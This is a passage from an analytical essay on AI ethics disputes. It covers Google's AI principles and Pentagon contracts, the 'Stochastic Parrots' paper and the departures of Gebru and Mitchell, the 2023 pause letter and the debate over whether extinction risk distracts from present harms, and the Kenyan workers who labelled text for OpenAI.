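Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that companies use ethics as cover but warns against the opposite mistake, which she calls "ethics bashing" and defines as treating moral philosophy as trivial because companies have misused its vocabulary. She defends ethics as a way of comparing policies, including the policy of letting companies regulate themselves. Critics also rely on moral arguments when they say that Google should not help select drone targets or that a court should never jail a person because of a score.

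Employees can use a company's published values to hold it to account. In their letter opposing Project Maven, Google employees quoted the company's motto, "don't be evil", and argued that the contract contradicted its stated values.

Google could point to decisions that cost it money. It gave up Maven, and in October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have, so the principles may not have been the deciding factor. Still, a company that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to cite the principles.

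### The 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its principles with a text under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The new text had no list of refused uses, and *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (Jersey Evening Post, 2025) reported that the section on weapons and surveillance had disappeared. Google's *AI Principles* now commits the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Conflict with international law, previously a ground for refusing work, became one of several things to take into account.

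In Google's *Responsible AI*, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, explained the change. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also cited global competition for leadership in AI, arguing that democracies should lead and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They said Google would still weigh benefits against risks and stay consistent with international law.

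The point about national security is serious, since someone who thinks democracies need good weapons to deter attack can reasonably object to a blanket refusal to build them. The other reasons explain less. The spread of AI is a reason to update a policy, but not obviously a reason to allow weapons work. A general framework for managing risk doesn't replace a promise to refuse certain jobs. Manyika and Hassabis never mentioned weapons or surveillance, so readers had to compare the two versions to find out what Google had removed.

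The practical importance of the change became clearer in April 2026, when Google announced a contract for classified military work, and on 1 May, when the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). This followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use. Google's contract permits any lawful government purpose, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese summary of BBC reporting. It excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only where they lack appropriate human oversight and control. This condition closely resembles the wording of the revised principles but would have been much harder to reconcile with the 2018 list.

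Several employees left. Alex Turner, a researcher who had tried to stop the deal from inside, published *Why I Left Google DeepMind* in July and reported that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". But Google had written in its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), published that February, that it updated them in 2025. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, resigned in October over military contracts with the United States and Israel. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who also left that month, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts under its acceptable use policy and its AI Principles.

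The revision supports the critics' point about enforcement. Google could drop its most specific commitments on its own whenever it chose, and nobody outside the company had any right to object. Governments can repeal laws too, but they usually have to do it in public and by a vote. By Wagner's standards, Google failed on stability and did poorly on openness.

The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that the principles were a cover from the start. The ban on weapons stood for more than six and a half years, and Google cited the principles when it turned away from a very large contract. Google could have made the promise sincerely and abandoned it once it had more to lose by keeping it. But the ban was narrower than many people assumed. Google signed Project Nimbus, its cloud and AI contract with Israel, in 2021, while the ban was in force, and Biddle reports that the contract supplies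 Israel's military and weapons manufacturers. Because the ban depended on a technology's principal purpose, Google could treat general-purpose tools as exempt.

Google's revision of its principles is hardly evidence for or against the claim that voluntary principles delay legislation. To support that claim, critics would need to find legislators who held off on acting because of Google's promise.

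## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the dismissals at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, and by the end of February 2021 Google had parted with both. The dispute began with a paper about language models, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Gebru and Mitchell had written it with several Google colleagues and with the linguist Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, both at the University of Washington. Google had a stake in the subject because it already used a large language model for parts of its search results, as Fortune (2020) reported.

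### The case against ever larger models

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, defined a language model as a system trained to predict how likely a word or other piece of text is, given the text around it. Developers had found that models scored better on standard tests when they had more training text and more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In 2019, Google's BERT had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. By early 2021, Google's Switch-C had 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes. The paper, subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", discussed drawbacks that the test scores didn't measure.

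Bender and colleagues began with energy use, citing an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They also noted that a warming climate harms people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, but nobody was building comparable models in their language, Dhivehi. The 284-tonne figure is a poor guide to ordinary training, because the procedure included an automated search through many possible designs. Training one basic BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The paper's more lasting point was that running a model for its users could eventually use more energy than training it.

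"Stochastic Parrots" also argued that a huge sample of the internet does not represent everybody. OpenAI had gathered the text for its GPT-2 model by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering could narrow the sample further. The text used to train Switch-C left out any page containing one of about 400 forbidden words, most of them sexual. This removes pornography, but it also removes pages on which gay men use a word like "twink" about themselves. Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for the problem of having a body of text that nobody has described and that has grown too large to describe afterwards. They proposed that developers budget for documentation and limit the size of their datasets to what they can document.

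Models also absorb the prejudices in their data. Earlier researchers had found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with negative words, and that models like GPT-3 could answer harmless prompts with abuse. Audits could expose some of these problems but not all of them. An auditor has to know beforehand which groups to test for, and the software that scores text for abuse can rate a sentence as more abusive just because it mentions a marginalised group. Face analysis had been easier to audit because a gender classifier gives one of two answers, while a language model can produce any sentence.

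The paper takes its name from its argument about meaning. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but a language model trains only on the forms. Readers habitually work out what the writer must have intended, even when there is no writer. Bender and colleagues therefore described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance). They pointed to studies in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding and showed how much the models had relied on them. If larger models were only getting better at exploiting such clues, their higher scores were not progress towards a machine that understood language, and the money and effort would have been better spent elsewhere.

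"Stochastic Parrots" also argued that fluent text is dangerous because readers trust it. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post "good morning" as "attack them". Bender and colleagues asked researchers to weigh the costs before starting a project, imagine how it might fail, consult the people it would affect and consider marking machine-written text so that readers could recognise it. They did not ask for a ban on large models.

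### Google's review and Gebru's departure

Gebru and Google agree that the company asked her to withdraw the paper from the FAccT conference, but they disagree about almost everything that led to the request. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains the two emails that are the main evidence. Gebru sent one to a staff group for women and their allies, and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, sent the other to employees.

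Dean wrote that the paper had reached the company's reviewers one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks' notice, and that it was approved and submitted before they had responded. A team from several departments then decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". Dean said the paper had ignored some research, such as work showing that newer models were much more energy-efficient and work on reducing bias.

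Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. In two months, she said, those staff had only asked her for updates. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Her manager could read her the criticisms from a "privileged and confidential" document, but she could not learn who had written them. She sent a detailed reply and got the same order again.

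Most of these claims are compatible, since a paper can circulate among colleagues for weeks and still enter formal review late. By Dean's own account, someone at Google had approved the paper. The main dispute is whether Google treated this paper as it treated others. Former colleagues said that Google applied the review policy "unevenly and discriminatorily", according to Healthcare IT News' *Google CEO weighs in on AI ethicist's controversial departure*. Google could have answered them by publishing how often it enforced the two-week rule.

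Dean's criticism of the paper's quality is harder to test, because the published version is not the draft that Google reviewed. Its footnotes cite web pages that the researchers consulted in January 2021. The published version discusses smaller models that match larger ones and tools for measuring energy use. It says much less about reducing bias in existing models, so that part of Dean's complaint has some force. But gaps in a paper's coverage of earlier research are a common reason to ask for revisions, and Gebru wrote that she had been working on a revision plan. Ordering the paper's withdrawal was a disproportionate response to those gaps. Google's use of language models in search gave it a motive to suppress criticism, though neither email shows that this motive was decisive.

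Google says Gebru resigned. According to Dean, she had sent a list of conditions, including the names of everyone consulted in the review, and had written that if Google refused she would leave and "work on an end date". On 2 December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her over an email to a staff group, in which she had urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for acting on them. Google reportedly considered that email "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Although Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, "fired" is the more accurate word because Google ended her employment without agreeing a date with her.

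### Mitchell's dismissal and the protests

Mitchell stayed at Google and objected, writing to the company that firing Gebru would be "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision", VentureBeat reported. Shortly afterwards Google locked her out of its systems and investigated her for five weeks. It dismissed her in February 2021 for what it called multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data, according to The National. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with a genuine breach of security rules. Google's public statement did not identify the files, so outsiders have little evidence to judge by.

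When the paper came out in March 2021, it listed four authors, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Google had given Gebru the option of removing its employees' names from the paper. In slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credited three more collaborators, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Readers of the published paper could not tell how many Google researchers had helped write it.

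More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition asking the company to explain its response to the research. Academics and campaigners also signed, The Hill reported in *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher*. Bloomberg quoted protesters who called the dismissal "an act of retaliation". By early February, some prominent AI researchers had left the company, according to AI News (2021).

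Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised a review of how Gebru had come to leave. Dean apologised to staff on the day Google dismissed Mitchell. The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* noted that he acknowledged the episode had led some Black and female employees to doubt that they belonged at Google, but did not apologise to Gebru directly. NDTV reported that Google also said it would grade executives on diversity goals and hire more human resources staff. Neither measure limits a manager's power to stop an unwelcome paper. Google researchers later cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, includes an April 2022 Bloomberg story headlined "Google Paper Cites Research at Center of Its Staff Firestorm".

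In December 2021 Gebru founded DAIR, where no employer with a product to protect could order her to withdraw her work. The institute was still active in November 2026, when Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who host the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 there, invited listeners to its fifth anniversary party in the notes to the episode *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026).

### What the parrots went on to do

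The phrase "stochastic parrot" became much better known than the paper, and many people took it to mean that language models could never do serious intellectual work. A counterexample came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to any given point stays very close to a simple estimate. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the news under the ironic headline *The stochastic parrots have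 apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), and later had to explain that he was joking.

The proof refutes the word "haphazardly", at least for current models. The hypothesis had been open for 167 years, so Claude had no accepted proof to copy, and a program that strung symbols together by luck would soon have produced a step that Lean rejected. The proof also refutes a stronger claim Bender made in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. She said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*.

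A milder version of that claim has some merit, since predicting the next word does not by itself reward truth. But developers now train models further, to follow instructions and prefer accurate answers. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) makes this point, and argues that "stochastic parrots" described models that had learned only to predict text and that today's models are nothing like them. Because of this further training, size alone does not explain what the models of 2026 can do.

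The paper's wording was more careful than the slogan. Bender and colleagues wrote that language models succeed only in tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". A defender could reply that writing a proof in Lean is such a task, since Lean checks only the form of each line. But if proving the Riemann hypothesis counts as manipulating form, the restriction excludes very little and no longer helps anyone predict where a model will fail.

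The argument is still debated as a claim about meaning rather than ability. Bender (2026) wrote that chatbots are "only manipulating linguistic form" in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article she finished ten months before the proof. For her, understanding language means working out what another person is trying to convey, using knowledge of that person and of what the two of them share. On that definition, proving a theorem, however hard, could not show that a model understands language. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale disagrees about meaning itself and holds that the models are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it", in a post that Belshaw discusses in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*.

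The 2021 paper denied that a model's text rests on "any model of the world", and this part of its claim about meaning can be tested. Researchers have since trained a small model only on the moves of Othello games and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered the representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match. This shows that a system can learn from form alone and still build a model of what the forms describe, but Othello is a simple game with strict rules, so the result does not prove that chatbots represent the real world.

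Some critics have changed their language. The writer Eryk Salvaggio said on his site, Cybernetic Forests, that he was stepping back from the parrot image for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and preferred the term "stochastic flocks".

The paper's advice about research has aged badly if the aim was to build capable machines. Bender and colleagues suspected that the pursuit of ever larger models had led their field "down the garden path", but that pursuit has since led to a proof of the most famous problem in mathematics. Their point about opportunity cost is harder to settle, because nobody knows what the same money would have achieved in other kinds of research, or for the many languages with little technological support.

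### Whether companies overstate what models can do

Bender has widened her criticism of language models to include the industry that sells them. In her encyclopedia article, she calls AI a "parlor trick". She starts with ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could use it in private. Bender argues that chatbots exploit the same habit of imagining a mind behind the words. Companies then group unrelated products under the name "AI", so a fluent chatbot lends credibility to software that predicts criminality from a photo of a face.

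She gives good examples of sellers who exaggerated. Workers in India handled payments for Amazon's supposedly automatic "just walk out" shops. She also summarises a 2022 review of documented failures, which found products built for impossible tasks, products that broke down in ordinary use, and vendors who misdescribed what they sold. These cases justify testing any product before relying on it, but they reveal little about the best language models.

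Bender and Hanna expanded the argument in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. The show notes to their interview on the radio program *Techtonic* cite a study of about 25,000 workers, which found that AI users saved an average of 3% of their working time. This is a fair reply to the productivity promises made at the time. However, the study measures how much ordinary workplaces gained from the tools of 2025 or earlier, and it cannot establish what models can do, especially those of late 2026.

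In mathematics, the recent mistake has been to expect too little of AI. A week before Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters were predicting one in 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Bender's article calls companies' claims about reasoning unsupported unless someone can explain how a system gets its results. That is a reasonable demand of a scientific theory of the models, but it is the wrong test of whether a model can do something, because a correct proof is correct even if nobody can explain how the model found it.

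### The arguments that do not need a weak model

Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that machine-written text enters human conversation without anyone being accountable for it. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) made nearly the same complaint about Claude's proof, saying that no human being could reasonably claim to understand it or be responsible for it. The statement also said that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, a doubt that the Lean checks answered the next day. The complaint about understanding is stronger, since Alpöge released the code without a readable paper explaining it.

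Lean let mathematicians trust the result without trusting the company or the model. Aaronson observed that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had to be retracted, while several without them did. Most people who use a chatbot have nothing like Lean. A man who asks about his chest pains gets a fluent answer he can't check, and the more often such answers are right, the less reason he will see to ask a doctor. DAIR claimed in *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023) that many of the harms predicted in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper had already occurred, and gave the example of an engineer who thought chatbots were sentient. One engineer is weak evidence of widespread harm, but his belief was the kind of mistake the paper had described.

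The environmental argument can grow stronger as models improve, because useful models attract more users. Gebru still makes it, telling Duran (2026) in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* that AI data centres aren't really necessary. Dean's objection about efficiency is also relevant, since total energy use depends on the energy each answer takes as well as how many people ask.

The case for documenting training data doesn't depend on models being weak either. Bender and colleagues could not inspect GPT-3's data, because OpenAI had not released it. But their remedy, to collect only as much data as a developer can thoroughly document, now seems to require giving up more than it did in 2021. A developer who followed it would probably have built much smaller models, without some of the abilities that came with size. Bender and colleagues could treat that as a small sacrifice at the time,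 because they doubted that the extra size would bring real progress.

A capable model can spread prejudice just as a weak one can, and perhaps more persuasively. The evidence of bias in "Stochastic Parrots" came from BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and developers have changed how they train models since then. Measuring how much bias remains in the models of 2026 would require new tests.

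## The 2023 pause letter and the dispute over extinction risk

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. "Stochastic Parrots" was the first work cited in the letter's notes. Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors on that paper rejected the letter within days. Their reply became one of the best-known statements of the view that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the people AI already harms.

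### The letter and the one-sentence statement

The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. In the letter, the institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on machine-made media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. It justified these proposals by citing fears that ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people.

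More than 1,100 people had signed when Kahn (2023) reported on the letter for Fortune. They included Elon Musk, who started the AI company xAI later that year, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The institute's page now lists 31,810 signatures. No general pause followed, though proposals to slow AI development returned in 2026.

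The heads of the leading companies signed a different statement, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

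The pause letter came from a campaign group that asked companies to stop their most valuable work, though critics often treat it and the May statement as one campaign by the industry. The May statement contained no specific request, so a chief executive could sign it and continue training new models. Goudarzi asked why people with such grave fears would keep releasing and improving the technology. Bender thought the signatories were pointing at a monster "to distract everyone from their practices", which she said included data theft, heavy energy use and the spread of bias.

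### The reply from Gebru, Bender and colleagues

In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, and noted that they had proposed them two years earlier. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They blamed longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm, and said the letter left out three kinds of harm: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

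They also objected to phrases like "powerful digital minds", arguing that such language leads people to trust a chatbot's answers too much and makes the machine seem responsible for what its builders have done. In response to the letter's call to give society time to adapt to AI, they said that companies were choosing to build ever larger models for profit and that regulation should constrain those choices. One footnote particularly offended them because it gave eugenics as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had paused, when eugenics had done actual harm and, in their view, still did.

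They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose when media is synthetic, document their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. They agreed with the institute that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions alone, but they also opposed leaving the decisions to academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money.

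The statement did not directly accuse the institute of misusing the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, but the citation was odd. The institute cited it to support the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. "Stochastic Parrots" had warned of nearly the opposite danger, that people would credit language models with an understanding they lacked. The paper did support the broader point that large models can do harm.

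The complaint that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms went too far. The institute had raised propaganda and job losses, and had asked for watermarks and liability. Its failure to mention data theft or the workers who label training data was a gap. The scorn for "human-competitive intelligence" also now looks less justified. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable the machine is, because a company that trains a brilliant model can still owe compensation to people the company injures.

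### Why people signed

Many of the signatories were less concerned about extinction than the rhetoric on either side suggests. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then a student and a recent graduate of MIT, asked 37 of them, in interviews and questionnaires, why they had signed, and summarised the answers in Communications of the ACM. Many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and many did not consider existential risk their main concern. All 37 thought companies were developing and deploying advanced AI too fast. Some hoped the letter would give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to push regulators to act faster or correct the public's understanding of AI.

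The 37 signatories interviewed shared many of the critics' worries, including convincing falsehoods, people's attachment to chatbots, unemployment, and the power of a few companies whose staff have similar backgrounds. Some also raised the abusive conditions in which people label training data. Thirty-seven people are too few to represent tens of thousands of signatories, and those who agreed to be interviewed may have been more thoughtful than the rest. But signing the letter is poor evidence that someone cared only about extinction.

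### The distraction argument

The distraction argument holds that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. Its steps are:

1. Public attention, research money and legislators' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses up some that would otherwise have gone to present harms.
3. The loss outweighs any good such talk does, because present harms are certain and extinction is speculative.
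4. People should therefore talk about extinction less.

The first premise is true at any given moment, but the totals can grow, and a frightened public may want more of every kind of AI regulation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) assume the second premise without testing it when they write that resources spent on one imagined future are "inevitably" redirected from something else. The third premise depends on how likely extinction is and on whether talking about it leads to anything useful.

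Bender's tweet added a claim about motive, that executives want to distract people. Most of the evidence concerns a separate question, whether they succeed. Nature's editors made their case in 2023 without accusing anyone of deliberate distraction. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and that serious discussion of actual risks is.

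The argument also depends on whether it concerns public attention, legislative time or funding. A newspaper reader can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can debate two bills in the same hour, so evidence about readers may not apply to lawmakers or funders.

### What happens to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw public attention away from the harms AI already causes. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about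 its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings for people who read the extinction headlines.

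| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted here because testing many hypotheses produces flukes. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Only the second experiment's result for impact suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses that threshold. The drop is about 5% of the scale's range, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, participants thought AI was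 more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

These results are evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about attention over months or years, since participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. Participants could also give both kinds of risk a 10, so they did not have to choose between them. The experiments did not study editors, who do have to choose, because a story about extinction can take the place of one about wages on a front page.

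Some readers think the study settles the whole dispute. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention long enough to distract from much else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that campaign or advise on technology, argue that these warnings have failed to produce lasting public engagement because people find their own deaths hard to think about and can't easily picture exponential growth. They found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. These findings weaken the distraction argument, but they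 give campaigners who want strict rules on AI a practical reason to talk about present harms.

### Research money and legislators' time

Survey experiments can't show where grants went. The best available clue, the growth in research papers, is ambiguous. Safety papers came to outnumber ethics papers in Silva's count, but ethics papers may have increased too. Too few of the safety papers dealt with catastrophic dangers for research on extinction to explain most of the growth.

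A proper test of displacement would require checking whether the same funders cut their grants for work on discrimination or labour after 2023, and estimating what donors would have done with the money if they hadn't funded AI safety. Someone who gives to AI safety out of concern for the far future might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention without ever considering AI ethics. The case for displacement is stronger for public research agencies with fixed AI budgets, because a grant for one field can directly replace a grant for the other.

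Warnings about extinction risk reached lawmakers. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in the European Parliament, and that November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Bareis and colleagues also cite SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety tests and made companies liable for certain catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

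These examples show that warnings about extinction influenced policymakers, but not that they displaced work on present harms. The EU still adopted its AI Act the year after von der Leyen's speech, so her interest in extinction did not stop Europe from legislating on present harms. Critics of SB 1047 would have to name a bill on present harms that failed because legislators were busy with SB 1047. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

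That paper also argues that the usual debate overlooks people outside rich countries, whichever side wins. It quotes an earlier criticism of those who aim to minimise future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

### The workers who labelled text for OpenAI

Critics often cite the workers in Nairobi whose job was to help make ChatGPT safe. OpenAI's models had learned from text on the internet and could reproduce its abuse, so the company wanted a second program to recognise violence, hate speech and sexual abuse and block them before they reached a user. Such a program learns from examples that people have labelled. From November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with an office in Nairobi, according to TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Some of the passages described child sexual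 abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail.

TIME found from payslips and internal documents that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama later gave the Guardian a range of $1.46 to $3.74. The Guardian's report, *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* (Rowe, 2023), put the number of workers at 51. According to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*, OpenAI's contract paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama had to pay for offices and managers out of that, so not all of the difference was profit. Condia reported that Sama defended its wages as more than double Kenya's minimum wage and well above a living wage. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the minimum wage is a low bar for work this disturbing.

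The workload is harder to establish. Three workers told TIME they had to read 150 to 250 passages a day, while Sama put the figure at 70, according to BigDATAwire. Mophat Okinyi, another worker, told the Guardian he read up to 700. Over a nine-hour shift, 700 passages would leave about 46 seconds for each, compared with nearly eight minutes at Sama's figure of 70.

Okinyi said that after months of reading about rapists he began to avoid people and suspect those around him. His pregnant wife told him he had changed, and left. A colleague, Richard Mathenge, supervised a team that ended each workday with a group call to talk about what they had read. In a petition to Kenya's parliament in July 2023, Okinyi, Mathenge and two others reported post-traumatic stress, depression, paranoia, insomnia and sexual dysfunction among the workers. These are the workers' own accounts, and no published medical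 study supports them, but they are consistent, and neither company denied that the material was disturbing.

The petition claimed that the workers had no psychological support, as quoted in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*. Sama said the workers could reach licensed therapists at any hour. Okinyi told the Guardian that the counsellors did not understand the work, which suggests that support existed but was inadequate. OpenAI said that Sama managed pay and mental health care and that workers could refuse assignments without penalty, according to Business Today. It told ITWeb Africa that the work was "challenging" and should be done "humanely and willingly", but did not answer the claims about illness.

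Sama ended the contract early in 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. TIME attributed the decision to the traumatic nature of the work, while Sama told the Guardian that it wanted to focus on labelling images. Sama had also begun a separate pilot for OpenAI that involved collecting images, some illegal in the United States. Employees heard that the reason was bad publicity from TIME's earlier report on Sama's work for Facebook.

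About 150 workers from several companies voted in May 2023 to form a union for content moderators. *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023) reports that the petitioners asked parliament to investigate Sama and similar firms, regulate the outsourcing of dangerous technology work, and recognise exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard. Cori Crider, whose organisation Foxglove supported them, did not expect the government to respond soon.

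In February 2026 the court again postponed its ruling in a separate lawsuit by 184 people who had moderated Facebook content for Sama, and the case was still undecided in April, Tech-ish reported. That month Sama announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta, Facebook's owner, ended a large contract, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). In November Sama told creditors it was liquidating and cited lawsuits, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). The liquidation could make it harder for the labellers to get compensation, because they worked for Sama and OpenAI had already said that Sama was responsible for their pay and care.

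Sama had made some changes by then, which Fairwork (2025), an Oxford project that rates employers, listed in a report. But Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reported that Kenyans were still doing underpaid work behind AI products after Sama's contracts ended, and that a Data Labelers Association was organising them.

The case shows that a company can injure people while making its product safer, and that a definition of safety limited to what the model does will miss those injuries. Even the pause letter's call for "liability for AI-caused harm" might not have covered them, since they came from building an AI system, not from anything the system did. The case is weaker evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. TIME published its investigation two months before the letter, and the petition and the Guardian's report came after both texts, when extinction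 was already in the headlines. Outsourcing, weak labour protection and slow courts explain the workers' position well enough without any such distraction.

### The "TESCREAL" argument

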